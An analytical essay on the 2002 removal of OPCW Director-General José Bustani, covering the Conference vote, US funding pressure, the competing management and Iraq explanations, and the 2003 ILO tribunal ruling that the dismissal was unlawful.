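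Member states waited the compulsory 24 hours for consensus but did not reach it because Brazil opposed the decision. On 22 April Reimann held a roll-call vote, in which each state declares its position by name. Afterwards he thanked Bustani for making the OPCW one of the leading disarmament organisations.

### Why 48 votes were enough

The Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The official report lists Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia as voting against. Disarmament Diplomacy counted only six votes against because it left out Belarus.

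| | Executive Council, 22 March | Conference, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 41 | 145 |
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Votes needed | 28 | 37 |
| Share of votes for and against | 77% | 87% |
| Share of all members | 41% | 33% |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

With 55 states voting for or against, the motion needed 37 votes for a two-thirds majority and received 48. Those 48 states were only a third of the membership, a smaller share than had backed the motion in the Council a month earlier, but the motion passed because abstentions no longer counted against it. Bustani had warned governments of this, yet 43 of them abstained. If 18 of those had voted no, the motion would have failed.

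Most of the votes for dismissal came from Europe. Every member of the European Union voted in favour except France, which abstained. Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea and Turkey also voted in favour. Nigeria and Botswana were the only African states to do so. Brazil, Cuba and Mexico voted against, and the other Latin American states that took part in the vote abstained. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, the United States and the United Kingdom voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and France abstained.

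Another 47 members did not take part in the vote. Of these, 32 had not come to The Hague, and the official report marks Gabon and Ukraine as absent. The report lists the other 13 as participants in the session but leaves them out of the tally. Unpaid contributions are the most likely explanation in most of these cases, because on 22 April the Conference had before it a list of states whose arrears would normally bar them from voting. One of the 13 was Moldova, which had sponsored the motion.

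Arrears became part of the argument over whether the vote was fair. Brazilian newspapers alleged that Washington had agreed to pay some states' arrears in return for their support, which an unnamed State Department official denied. Several states reportedly settled their debts in the last days or hours before the vote, which restored their right to take part, but that does not show who provided the money. If arrears were the reason Moldova was absent from the tally, the allegation is less plausible, since a government buying votes would presumably have paid a sponsor's arrears first.

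### The threat over contributions

The United States was responsible for 22% of the OPCW's budget. States' contributions for 2003 came to about €64 million, 9.9% more than in 2002 (Tregonning, 2002, *CWC Report*), which puts the American share for 2002 at roughly €13 million. The organisation had already cut inspections for lack of money, so it could not easily have done without that sum.

Bustani wrote on 2 April that the United States was threatening not to pay unless he left. An OPCW official whom Brugger did not name described "implicit threats" to withhold the rest of the year's dues. Bustani made the stronger claim, but he was a party to the dispute. The official may well have been one of his subordinates, so the two reports are not clearly independent. Neither report quotes an American official.

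Washington's later conduct is consistent with the allegation. After the vote, a US official indicated to Brugger that the government would speed up payment of its arrears. On 15 May, 23 days after the dismissal, the United States paid the rest of its 2002 contribution, as Tregonning reported, and almost half of what it owed for inspections of its own chemical weapons sites. But a government that distrusted the OPCW's management might also have withheld money until that management changed, without making any threat.

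The reports contain much less about why other states voted as they did. Brugger wrote that the threat had led to speculation that some states went along with Washington to protect the OPCW's funding. Similarly, Douglas Scott, head of the Markland Group, a Canadian organisation concerned with disarmament treaties, thought some supporters might feel compelled to save the OPCW from collapse, as he wrote in a paper for the delegates. Neither man named a government that had given this reason.

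Some governments that supported Bustani's removal had their own reasons. Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea had joined the approach to Brazil in January, before the dispute over dues became public. Symons told the Lords that Britain had complained to Bustani several times in 2001 about the fall in inspections. Another British minister, Mike O'Brien, gave a different reason in Hansard (2002): Britain wanted Bustani to step down because a significant number of Council members had lost confidence in him. Such reasoning can lead one government after another to withdraw its support without any of them being threatened.

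The threat may have mattered most among the states that abstained. A government that liked Bustani but feared for the budget could make his dismissal easier by abstaining, without publicly voting against him. The roll call does not show which governments abstained for this reason and which simply did not want to take sides.

### Finding a successor

John Gee, the deputy whose post Bustani had reportedly offered to an American, became acting head of the OPCW. On 24 April the Conference suspended its session until the Council could recommend a new Director-General, and set 10 June as the latest date for reconvening. This followed the Convention's procedure for appointing a Director-General, but the Conference had dismissed Bustani without a Council recommendation, a month after the Council failed to agree on a motion against him.

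Observers expected the replacement to come from Latin America, but at the end of May the Latin American and Caribbean group announced that it would not nominate anyone. The Council still had no nominees when it met on 31 May, so it asked all member states, particularly developing countries, to propose qualified people by 24 June.

Ethiopia, Pakistan, Slovakia and Argentina eventually put forward eligible candidates. When Argentina nominated Rogelio Pfirter, a former undersecretary for foreign policy, the other three governments withdrew theirs. The Council recommended him on 16 July. On 25 July, three months after removing Bustani, the Conference appointed Pfirter by acclamation for four years. Gordon (2002) reported in *New OPCW Head Appointed* that State Department spokesman Richard Boucher welcomed the choice the same day and said Pfirter would "do an excellent job".

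## Were the charges against Bustani the real reason for his removal?

The US government publicly said José Bustani had to go because he managed the OPCW badly. Bustani said his approaches to Iraq had angered Washington. In 2005, a retired American diplomat who had been a deputy to the official running the campaign to remove him partly supported Bustani's account.

The State Department presented its charges several times, which is why accounts date them differently. Bustani received one version on 28 February 2002 and a revised one on 1 March. A paper listing about thirty complaints followed on 6 March, and a public fact sheet on 2 April. The Congressional Research Service (2002) summarised the charges as disdain for the Executive Council and inappropriate administrative and budget policies, among others. Bustani answered in 61 numbered paragraphs, which the OPCW circulated before the special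 session. He declined to discuss anything from before his re-election in May 2000.

### Money and inspections

In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) told delegates on 21 April that Bustani had proposed budgets governments could not accept and had failed to match spending to income. He said that during the 2001 financial crisis the Council had struggled to get clear figures and the OPCW had severely cut its inspections. He acknowledged that the difficulties were "not solely of the Director-General's making".

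The crisis came partly from the way the OPCW budgeted. Besides assessed contributions, it relied on repayments from states with chemical weapons, which must pay for inspections of their weapons sites. The Secretariat estimated these repayments from each state's plans for destroying its weapons. If a state fell behind, the inspectors had less to inspect, the state owed less, and the budget fell short. Bustani said that this had caused the 2000 deficit, and that the Conference had accepted the explanation in May 2001 without blaming him.

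Bustani blamed the 2001 cuts on members that paid late. The financial regulations let him spend only the cash he had, and money that arrived after December had to be returned to the members as a surplus. The OPCW therefore spent €56 million of the €59.6 million it was owed that year. He wrote that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget for 2001, had alone blocked an attempt that spring to guarantee funding, and still owed €1.6 million. When the members discussed the 2002 budget, one government set the ceiling and the others were told to "take it as a cold fact".

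The US General Accounting Office (2002), which audits for Congress, checked much of this in *Chemical Weapons*, published six months after the dismissal. It confirmed that the Secretariat's forecasts were poor. The budgets included expected dues from 30 states that had not paid for at least two years. They also overestimated repayments for inspections every year from 1997 and underestimated staff costs from 2000. The OPCW's external auditor and its financial advisory body had been asking for more realistic budgets since 1998. The advisory body also found that the Secretariat had known about the 2000 shortfall and should have managed its money more carefully.

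The auditors' findings also support part of Bustani's defence. The United States owed $1.4 million of the roughly $2 million in overdue repayments. The Secretariat could not leave non-payers out of the budget without the Conference's approval. The State Department itself told the auditors that the states with chemical weapons had overstated their planned destruction by 30% or more.

| Inspections in 2001 | Planned | Carried out | Share |
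|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 293 | 200 | 68% |
| Commercial chemical plants | 132 | 75 | 57% |

The Secretariat cut visits to commercial plants first because nobody reimburses it for them. The drop in visits was serious, but no auditor accused Bustani of impropriety. He pointed out that successive American directors, nominated by Washington, had run the OPCW's finances and administration since 1993.

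"Financial mismanagement" is therefore a fair description of the forecasting, unless it is taken to mean dishonesty. By October 2002 the Secretariat had begun to leave non-payers out of its internal spending plans and had lowered its estimates of inspection income by 30%. Bustani could probably have taken the first step himself. But better forecasts would not have paid for the missing inspections. John Gee, the deputy whom Washington wanted as acting head, told the auditors that the budget might have to rise by half to keep up with the expected inspection work. The State Department had criticised Bustani for requesting "double-digit" increases. He had warned the delegates that the large contributors would agree to no more than 10% for 2003, whoever was in charge, and the eventual increase was just within that limit.

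### Staff, the Council and John Gee

Mahley also accused Bustani of "arbitrary and capricious" personnel practices, but gave few examples in public. He was more specific at a meeting with American OPCW staff on 18 March. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (Mills, 2002), an informal note written the same day, is one person's recollection of that meeting. According to the note, Mahley was angry that Bustani had taken responsibilities away from Gee and given two of Gee's branches to a Russian official, Batsanov. This left a Russian as the only alternative to Bustani inside the Secretariat, although Bustani knew that Washington would never accept a Russian as Director-General.

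Bustani had already answered a similar charge. He wrote that he had moved the health and safety branch and the confidentiality office, apparently the same two branches, so that he and Gee could concentrate on running the Secretariat. Gee still chaired the committees on contracts and contract renewals, he wrote, and no inspection plan was valid without Gee's signature. Both accounts can be true, since a deputy can keep his committees but lose direct control of staff. Bustani's offer in April to give Gee's post to an American chosen by Washington is harder to defend. Mahley told the delegates that the offer also ignored the Convention's rule on appointing staff for their efficiency, competence and integrity.

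Another complaint was that staff lawsuits had cost the OPCW "millions of dollars". Bustani said the cost was $408,936, for the six cases the OPCW had lost out of ten decided, and that some of the cases had challenged decisions of the Conference. He noted that the World Health Organization had faced 68 cases over the same period, compared with 14 for the OPCW. The comparison does little to support his defence, because the WHO had several thousand staff and the OPCW about 500. He conceded that morale was sometimes low, and blamed unstable funding, the limit on how long staff could serve, and the lack of a pension fund.

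Bustani said the Council's members had deadlocked over money. At one session they took 5 decisions and deferred 27. He admitted he had once objected to a document that would have taken inspection planning away from the Secretariat, because he thought governments with a say in the planning might be able to predict when inspectors would come.

The General Accounting Office might have settled some of these questions, since Senator Jesse Helms had asked it for a full review of the OPCW's management. But when its auditors visited The Hague in May 2002, OPCW and State Department officials restricted their access to staff and documents. The auditors met Gee and a few others but could not assess personnel management, administration or internal audit. The State Department disputed that they had needed to narrow their review. Bustani had already left, so he cannot have been responsible for the restrictions.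 No outsider has tested the charges about his treatment of staff.

Disarmament Diplomacy reported that two disarmament specialists reached different conclusions at the time. Trevor Findlay, who headed the London verification centre VERTIC, wrote that the OPCW's management and transparency "leave a lot to be desired", but he thought the American campaign was clumsy and Washington was partly to blame for the organisation's state. Douglas Scott of the Markland Group traced about a quarter of the complaints to the inadequate budget. He found no allegation of corruption, disobeying the Conference or the Council, or exceeding legal powers, which he considered the possible grounds for dismissal.

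### Inspections in the United States

The State Department accused Bustani of bias and of using industry inspections to punish the United States. He replied that each inspection plan needed four signatures, including those of Gee and the directors of verification and inspection. In March 2001 he decided to carry out 25 industry inspections in two months, which changed the existing plan only by reducing the number in the United States. He wrote that American companies had received many visits that year because Washington had declared its chemical industry three years late.

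In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani described the alleged bias as equal treatment. He said inspectors should have the same access in every country and governments should not be able to choose what inspectors may check. He also said that soon after his first election, one member state, which he did not name, had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report.

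After his dismissal, Bustani accused John Bolton, the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, of interfering with inspections. He wrote in a Brazilian academic journal in 2002 that Bolton had telephoned him in June 2001 "in a menacing tone". He told the French newspaper Le Monde that Bolton wanted some American inspection results overlooked and certain Americans hired. The Associated Press repeated both claims in a 2005 article printed by the Sun Journal, while the US Senate was considering Bolton for ambassador to the UN. Bolton declined to comment on the article. Bustani's account is the only evidence of what was said on the call, but the call came a few weeks after the burst of inspections, so an American complaint about them at that time is plausible.

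### Did he exceed his mandate?

The remaining charges concerned what Bustani wanted the OPCW to do. The State Department objected to several of his initiatives, including an offer of OPCW expertise against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bustani replied that the Convention already required the OPCW to help members attacked with chemical weapons, whether the attacker was a government or a terrorist group. The Americans also thought he neglected the OPCW's main work, including inspections. He answered that he had followed the governing bodies' guidance to cut inspections and cooperation with developing countries in equal proportion. The General Accounting Office's figures support him, showing that both fell by about a third in 2001.

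The day after the vote, Mahley (2002), in *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley*, compared the OPCW to a company, with the Conference representing the shareholders, the Council as the board, and the Director-General as a chief executive who served at the members' "pleasure". In his view, the Director-General should promote universal membership with energy and broad vision, but take unclear questions to the Council and not "free-lance" on controversial ones. Mahley said the United States had put these views to Bustani as early as 1998. If so, the disagreement about his role predated the Bush administration, which took office in 2001.

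Bustani objected most to the idea that he served at the members' pleasure. He told the delegates that no international organisation had ever dismissed its head mid-term. Half of the American contribution for 2002, €6 million, was still unpaid, and he asked whether that was too high a price for the OPCW's independence.

### The Iraq explanation

Iraq had not joined the Convention. UN weapons inspectors had withdrawn from the country in 1998 after a dispute with its government, and by early 2002 the Bush administration was claiming that Iraq still had a chemical weapons programme. Bustani wanted Iraq to join, which would have required it to accept OPCW inspectors under a treaty it had chosen to enter.

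Lord Rea, a Labour peer, put the resulting theory to the British government in the House of Lords. He suggested that Iraq regarded the UN's inspectorate, UNMOVIC, as dominated by the United States, but that Bustani might persuade Iraq to accept the OPCW instead. That would remove "a major pretext" for an American attack. Baroness Symons, answering for the government, dismissed much of this as conjecture.

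Bustani's writings confirm part of the theory. He had suggested to members of the Security Council that involving the OPCW, through Iraqi membership, might break the impasse over inspections. He cited his duty to seek universal membership and Resolution 687, which he said called on Iraq to join the Convention. The duty is the better argument, because the Security Council adopted the resolution in 1991, before the Convention existed. In February 2002 he also wrote to Secretary of State Powell that a letter from Powell had supported his efforts to bring in "countries of proliferation concern". He is unlikely to have invented this, since Powell would have known what his own letter said.

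The proposal also raised the question of who would inspect Iraq. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, controlled the inspections there. If the OPCW had taken over the chemical part, a body where the United States had no veto would have judged whether Iraq had disarmed. According to the Associated Press, Bolton's office wrote in March 2002 that Bustani was seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq and should leave the matter to the Security Council. The General Accounting Office also listed interference with the UN's inspections in Iraq among Washington's complaints.

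American officials were reluctant to discuss Iraq in public. When a reporter asked State Department spokesman Richard Boucher on 20 March whether the campaign had anything to do with the OPCW's role in Iraq, he answered only that it was a question of how the organisation operated. Mahley did not mention Iraq in his speech to the Conference. On 29 March an unnamed State Department official called Bustani's claim that he stood in the way of an invasion "silly" and said there had been no need to bring up Iraq at all, although the State Department had already done so in its own list of complaints.

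### Bolton's part

Two American officials spoke on the record to the Associated Press about the campaign. Ralph Earle, a veteran arms negotiator, said that he and others in Bolton's bureau had become unhappy with what they saw as mismanagement, and that Bustani had "a big ego" and acted on his own. Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat and one of Bolton's senior deputies until June 2002, agreed with Earle that the idea of removing Bustani did not come from Bolton, but said Bolton "leaped on it enthusiastically" and took charge. She described the Iraq initiative as the final blow that "made Bolton decide he had to go."

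Bolton went to The Hague on the eve of the Council's March meeting to ask Bustani to resign, according to US and OPCW officials. Bob Rigg, one of Bustani's aides, said that when Bustani refused, Bolton replied with something like "Now we'll do it the other way" and walked out. On the day of the dismissal, Bolton told reporters in Moscow that the OPCW had faced a crisis of confidence in its leadership. He also said that it had "inadequate financial resources", which had been Bustani's main argument in his own defence.

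In a 2003 interview, Bolton called Iraq "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities. This claim about the limits of Bustani's job is compatible with Bohlen's account of why Bolton acted. Earle and Bohlen both disagreed with Bolton about those limits. They thought Bustani's job included recruiting new members, Iraq among them, but that he should have consulted Washington first. Bustani, by then Brazil's ambassador in London, told the Associated Press through an intermediary that he had nothing to add.

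### Why Britain and others voted for removal

Symons's explanation to the Lords was the fullest that any government supporting the Americans gave in public. According to Hansard, she credited Bustani with setting up a worldwide inspection system but held him partly responsible for the financial difficulties of 2001. She said inspections had fallen almost 50% below the normal schedule, though the decline was nearly that steep at commercial plants but smaller overall. She also listed two causes that Bustani himself had given, late payments and structural problems in the organisation. She said Britain and others had wanted to find the cause of the problems, and Bustani had not cooperated as they expected.

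Her evidence has an obvious weakness. She admitted that she had not known about the dispute until she saw Rea's question, and that she relied on official briefings. When he asked whether she knew that the United States had capped the OPCW's funding and then failed to pay its own dues, she said she did not. Lord Avebury objected that ministers were publicly accusing a man who had never had a formal chance to answer.

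Two days after the vote, Ben Bradshaw, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that Bustani had been removed because he had lost support in the Council, the same reason his colleague Mike O'Brien gave (Hansard, 2002). Bradshaw added that the OPCW needed someone all its members could trust, but he did not mention inspections or money. Loss of support is a partly circular reason, because Britain was one of the 17 Council members whose votes had shown it.

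The Associated Press reported Britain's vote alongside a leaked British document, according to which Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed in April 2002, about two weeks before the dismissal, to join an eventual American attack on Iraq. The timing is suggestive, but Britain had already voted against Bustani on 22 March. Iraq is an even less likely motive for Germany, which joined the January approach to Brazil and co-sponsored the draft decision but refused to take part in the 2003 invasion.

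Another possible motive appears in Mills's note of the meeting on 18 March. According to Mahley, the European Union had concluded that Bustani had to resign for the good of the OPCW because the United States would not give way, and had told him so that morning. Mahley also said that Washington would pay nothing more if Bustani stayed, and was prepared to "bring the Organization down". Mahley had an interest in presenting the Europeans as allies. If he described their position accurately, they acted because of the damage Washington was willing to do, rather than because of the charges or Iraq.

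### Weighing the two explanations

Documents from 2002 show that the financial complaints had some substance and that Iraq was among the American grievances, but not how much weight Washington gave to each. The best witness on that question is Bohlen, who worked in Bolton's bureau and had no evident reason to favour Bustani. But she was speaking three years later, during a fight over Bolton's nomination, about a decision someone else had made.

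Her account supports a limited version of the Iraq explanation, in which Bolton lost patience with an international official who was interfering in a dispute that Washington wanted to control. In the stronger version, the Americans removed Bustani because his inspectors might have found no weapons and so undermined the case for war. The Associated Press drew that connection, noting that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Rigg believed that the Americans could not rely on the OPCW to produce the findings they wanted. However, he was not party to their discussions, and according to his author note on openDemocracy, he had resigned from the OPCW in protest at the dismissal. Reimann, who had chaired the special session, said only that many people believed something similar and that it "could be the case".

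The stronger version could be true even if American officials believed that Iraq had weapons, because they could have feared that a small inspectorate would miss them and clear Iraq by mistake. But neither Bustani in his letters nor the Associated Press's witnesses reported an Iraqi promise to join the Convention, so the danger to American plans may have been remote.

The timing fits a combination of the two motives, Iraq and Bustani's management, better than either alone. Bustani was already seeking Iraqi membership before Washington sponsored his re-election in May 2000, so that effort alone cannot explain why Washington later turned against him. The budget deficit, the cuts in inspections and the new US administration all came after the re-election. According to Mills's note, Mahley called the reappointment a grievous error by the previous administration. By Earle's and Bohlen's accounts,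 officials who thought Bustani a poor manager had already suggested replacing him, and Bolton took up the idea because of Iraq. The delegates in The Hague did not have to choose between these reasons, because the decision they adopted mentioned only a lack of confidence. The tribunal that later heard Bustani's case called the American allegations "extremely vague".

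## What did the tribunal rule in 2003, and what did it change?

On 15 March 2002, the OPCW's Legal Adviser gave Director-General José Bustani an opinion that the member states could not remove him before his term ended. The Adviser also presented it orally to the Executive Council. The Conference of the States Parties dismissed Bustani five weeks later. He took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which ruled for him in July 2003 on somewhat narrower grounds than the Adviser's.

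### The Legal Adviser's opinion

The opinion, barely more than a page long, starts from the Director-General's four-year term, the two duties in paragraphs 46 and 47 of the Convention's Article VIII, and paragraph 49, which grants whatever immunities the Director-General needs to work independently. The Adviser concluded that member states may not take any action against a Director-General that would endanger this independence. The Convention has no clause on ending an appointment early, and the Conference had already had the chance not to renew Bustani's appointment in 2000. Only Bustani could end the contract early, because his letter of appointment allowed him to resign.

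The Adviser belonged to Bustani's own staff, and Bustani circulated the opinion on 21 April, the day the special session opened. The argument from silence is also inconclusive. The drafters may have left out a dismissal clause because they wanted no dismissals, or because they thought the Conference's general power, on which the motion's sponsors relied, was enough. Paragraph 49 is weak support too, since immunities usually protect officials against national authorities, not their own organisation. The fixed term is a better argument, because if the Conference could end an appointment whenever it liked, the words "for a term of four years" would set only a maximum.

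In its November 2002 answer to Bustani's complaint, the OPCW argued the opposite of what its Legal Adviser had advised in March. It said the Convention did provide legal grounds for ending the appointment, and that a lack of confidence was an exceptional circumstance that justified using them. It also said Bustani had been re-elected early, in 2000, because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been long enough to find one, since the members had found his successor within months.

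### Could the judges hear the case?

Bustani filed his complaint with the Administrative Tribunal on 19 July 2002. Three judges, Michel Gentot, James Hugessen and Mary Gaudron, decided it on the written submissions, because neither side had asked for a hearing. They devoted more of the judgment to whether they could hear the case than to whether the dismissal was lawful.

In 1997 the OPCW had accepted the tribunal's authority over staff complaints, but its lawyers argued that the Director-General was not a staff member. The staff regulations place staff members under the Director-General's authority, and the staff rules apply to people the Director-General has appointed. Neither description fits the Director-General. Bustani's letters of appointment also did not name the tribunal as the place to settle disputes. The lawyers added that UNESCO had noticed the same gap in its own arrangements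 and closed it in 1999 with a clause in its Director-General's contract, which the OPCW had not done.

The judges easily found that the tribunal's own statute, which covers "officials", applied to Bustani, since the head of the Secretariat was plainly the OPCW's most senior official. The OPCW's rules used the narrower term "staff member", which was harder to apply to him. The judges noted that the body that appointed Bustani had set his benefits by reference to the staff regulations and rules. They also cited paragraph 46 of the Convention, which bans "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff" from taking outside instructions and so places the head among the staff. The clause that restricted Bustani therefore helped give him access to a court, because a Director-General with the duties of an international civil servant also has the right to complain as one.

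The judges thought UNESCO's clause had cleared up a doubt at UNESCO but did not prove that the heads of organisations without such a clause had no access to the tribunal. The OPCW also cited two older judgments, in which the tribunal had held that it has only the powers its statute gives it and that the parties must expressly agree to anything more. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (the ILO tribunal), a law journal article, describes one of them as being about housing disputes unrelated to the terms of employment. The length of an official's appointment is much closer to the centre of the tribunal's work.

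The judges could also have pointed out that the OPCW's members applied the staff rules to Bustani when they calculated the cost of removing him, yet the organisation later denied that those rules gave him a right of appeal.

The OPCW's other objection was that the staff regulations allow appeals only against administrative decisions, and the vote was a political decision by its highest political body. Its lawyers cited the tribunal's refusal to review the International Telecommunication Union's resolution. The judges answered that the Conference's vote, unlike that resolution, ended one person's appointment early. They held that such a vote is "an administrative decision, even if it is based on political considerations", and remains one when the highest organ takes it. If they had accepted the OPCW's argument, any organisation could have prevented review of a dismissal by having its plenary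 body vote on it.

The last objection, which the judges found more delicate, was that Bustani had not gone to the internal Appeals Council first. But the Director-General sets up that council and makes the final decision on its advice, so a body created under Bustani's own authority would have reviewed a vote of the Conference, and his successor would have decided the outcome. Both sides agreed that this made no sense. The OPCW said he could have tried negotiation, a mediator or arbitration instead. The judges held that unsuitable rules could not deprive an official of a hearing before a judicial body, and they allowed him to bring his case directly to the tribunal.

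The judges supported this with a staff rule that permits direct appeals. The rule, reprinted in a note to the judgment, requires the Director-General's agreement, and the judges did not explain who had given it. Their conclusion rests more on the broader principle that an official must have access to some court.

### Why the dismissal was unlawful

The tribunal rejected Bustani's claim that the special session broke the Conference's rules, finding that the members had convened it correctly. It also accepted that the Conference has broad competence to examine problems within the Convention's scope, including the work of the Secretariat. The ruling did not go as far as the Legal Adviser's view that the Convention rules out any removal during a term.

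The judges objected to the reasons given for removing Bustani, which they called "extremely vague". They knew of the American complaints and his answers, and were willing to assume that the majority had meant to endorse the complaints. But the decision mentioned only a lack of confidence, and did not identify any act by Bustani or any rule he had broken. He had argued that he could not answer such a vague accusation. This is hard to dispute, because a lack of confidence describes the voters' attitude rather than anything the person removed has done.

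The judges then reasoned that a fixed term helps protect the independence of an international organisation's head. If the appointing body could end the appointment at its "unfettered discretion", officials would be exposed to pressure and to political change. That would violate the principles behind paragraphs 46 and 47 of the Convention, which ban officials from taking outside instructions and forbid governments to influence the staff. The judges thereby extended those paragraphs to a case their wording does not mention, a vote by the members in the proper organ.

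As a cautious exception, the judges did not rule out that a conference might remove a head for grave misconduct. Because such a removal would be a punishment, the person would first need the chance to mount an effective defence before "an independent and impartial body". This amounts to removal for cause, meaning dismissal only on stated grounds that somebody has to prove. Bustani had answered the charges in writing and addressed the delegates before they voted, yet the judges held that he had no procedural guarantee, so a chance to speak to the governments about to vote is evidently not enough.

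The judges mentioned only grave misconduct as a ground for removal. They did not discuss a head who is honest but incompetent, or too ill to work, and the judgment does not settle whether such a head could be removed. Bustani's critics had accused him mostly of bad management, so on a strict reading the members would have had to wait until 2005 even if every complaint about his budgets had been true. On a looser reading, the judges ruled out only unlimited discretion, and an organisation could add other grounds if it defined them beforehand and provided a fair hearing.

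The judgment rests on two findings, that the dismissal broke Bustani's contract and that it contravened the general principles of international civil service law. An organisation could avoid the first by writing a right of dismissal into the contract. No such clause was before the tribunal, but the second finding might still apply to one that let the members dismiss at will, because the judges thought such a power incompatible with how international organisations are supposed to work.

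### The American pressure

The judges left some arguments undecided, including Bustani's claim that the Conference had misused its authority by giving in to an American threat over contributions. They could set the dismissal aside without it. They did write that the Conference had acted "at the insistent request of the United States" and had "felt bound" to end the appointment. Ana Stanič's case note, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2004), singles out the first phrase as a finding, but it concerns how the vote came about. The judges did not rule that the United States had broken its duty under paragraph 47, and after the Yakimetz opinion a staff tribunal could not have done so.

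A fuller examination might have had more evidence to consider. *A Relevância do Acórdão Bustani do Tribunal Administrativo da OIT* (Silva, 2016) quotes from an article that Bustani published in 2002. Bustani wrote that ambassadors in The Hague had admitted to him that their governments were under extreme American pressure, including the threat over dues. He also printed what he said was a note from the US embassy to Brazil's foreign ministry. It contains a complaint that Brazilian diplomats were "making active attempts to block action" and a request for a quick vote "without further hindrance or delay". If the note is genuine, it shows one government putting pressure on another, which paragraph 47 does not forbid. The ambassadors' admissions would be better evidence of the threat, but Bustani is the only public source for them.

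### What Bustani won

| | Bustani's claim | The award |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal | Annulment | Set aside |
| Lost pay | Three years and three weeks | Salary and benefits to 12 May 2005, without the representation allowance and less any severance already paid |
| Moral injury | €1,000,000 | €50,000 |
| Legal costs | All fees and expenses | €5,000 |

Bustani had promised to give the million euros to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries. The judges said he could use the €50,000 as he wished.

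Bustani did not ask for his job back, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had taken office six days after Bustani filed his complaint. The tribunal set aside the decision to remove Bustani on 16 July 2003, almost 15 months after the vote. The ruling therefore cleared his name and entitled him to pay, but left Pfirter in office.

The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) gave Pfirter a net base salary of up to $142,813 a year. At that rate, the salary award for Bustani's three lost years would be roughly $430,000, before any cost-of-living supplement or deductions. With the other awards, the OPCW faced a bill of about 1% of one year's budget, shared by all its members, including Brazil, which had voted against the dismissal. This was a modest cost for governments that had feared losing the American contribution, and a similar bill would probably not deter them another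 time.

### How the members responded

In September 2003 the US embassy in The Hague sent Washington a briefing for the next session of the Executive Council. According to the partial text in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the embassy thought it might keep formal discussion of the ruling to a minimum, but called the ruling "the elephant in the corner". It expected other delegations to ask repeatedly in private how the United States wanted to respond, even though the judgment was against the OPCW as a whole.

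The Conference took up the ruling a month later, under "any other business". The OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2003) records that the members noted the judgment and instructed the organisation's lawyers to approach Bustani's lawyers about a full and final settlement. The OPCW reserved the right to ask the tribunal to review the damages if the talks failed. Brazil, Canada and the United States made statements.

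The reservation concerned only the money, so the members did not formally contest the finding that they had acted unlawfully, though they did not endorse it either. Negotiating over an award that a court has already made is also hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's 1954 opinion on the UN's loyalty cases. That opinion did not cover the OPCW, and a voluntary settlement is not a refusal to pay. Still, Bustani was being invited to negotiate with an organisation that had kept open the option of challenging the amount.

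### Did the tribunal mistake a political act for a staff matter?

*Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, describes the head of an international organisation as both an employee with a contract and the holder of an office with a "constitutional" part in how the organisation works. It criticises the judges for treating Bustani as far as possible as an employee and only occasionally considering his wider office.

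This criticism has a serious political basis. The Director-General decides how a treaty's inspection system operates, and those decisions affect member states' security. Governments normally expect to be able to replace a senior official whose direction they disagree with, and many national parliaments can dismiss a government without proving wrongdoing. An ordinary employee's protection against unfair dismissal may not suit someone with that much influence. Ambassador Mahley relied on the same idea when he compared the Director-General to a chief executive.

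*The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT: Constitutionalism in disguise?* (2004) criticises how the judges reached their ruling. Lawyers have traditionally judged international organisations by whether their actions help them carry out their functions. A constitutional approach, as the article uses the term, limits what an organisation may do, however useful the act might be. The article argues that the judges took a shortcut by removing the political content of a highly political decision to bring it under legal control, without admitting that they were doing so. It partly approves of the ruling, however, because the result favours a constitutional approach in practice.

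Treating the constitutional dispute as an employment claim had practical advantages. According to the same article, the doctrine that an organisation may not exceed its powers has little force once the members generally accept what it has done. A vote of the plenary organ comes close to general acceptance, although 48 votes out of 145 hardly amount to it. A contract claim avoids this difficulty, because the members' approval does not cancel a debt to the employee. The tribunal also had authority over contracts, including Bustani's, but not over wider constitutional questions.

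The employee's view also answers part of the political objection. Member states don't have to keep a Director-General indefinitely, since they choose one every four years and nobody may serve more than two terms. Allowing dismissal at any time would mainly help governments that want influence between those dates, when an inspector may have to report something unwelcome. Unlike a national government that can fall to a vote of no confidence, the OPCW's head is not supposed to reflect a majority. The objection still holds for a Director-General who is failing at the job early in a term, and members have no clear way under the judgment to deal with that.

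Silva, a Brazilian law professor, gives the most favourable reading of the judgment. She calls it a watershed comparable to the International Court's 1949 opinion, which recognised that the UN has its own legal personality. In her view, the tribunal strengthened another essential feature of international organisations, their autonomy, meaning the ability to form and express a will distinct from that of their members. This overstates the judgment's significance, because the tribunal protected an official against the organisation's highest organ, whose vote was, at least formally, the organisation's own will. It was also a staff tribunal, and its order bound only the OPCW. Silva relies heavily on Bustani's account of events and treats his Iraqi initiative as the established cause of the campaign against him, which the evidence only partly supports.

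### The contracts of later Directors-General

The Conference had a chance to fill the gap in the rules when it appointed Pfirter on 25 July 2002. The Legal Adviser had told its members months earlier that the Convention did not mention dismissal. The new terms of appointment they adopted that day cover salary, an entertainment allowance, rent on a residence, and benefits matching those of senior staff. They also allow the Director-General to resign with six months' written notice to the Council. But they have no provision for the members to end the appointment and, unlike UNESCO's contract, do not name a court for disputes.

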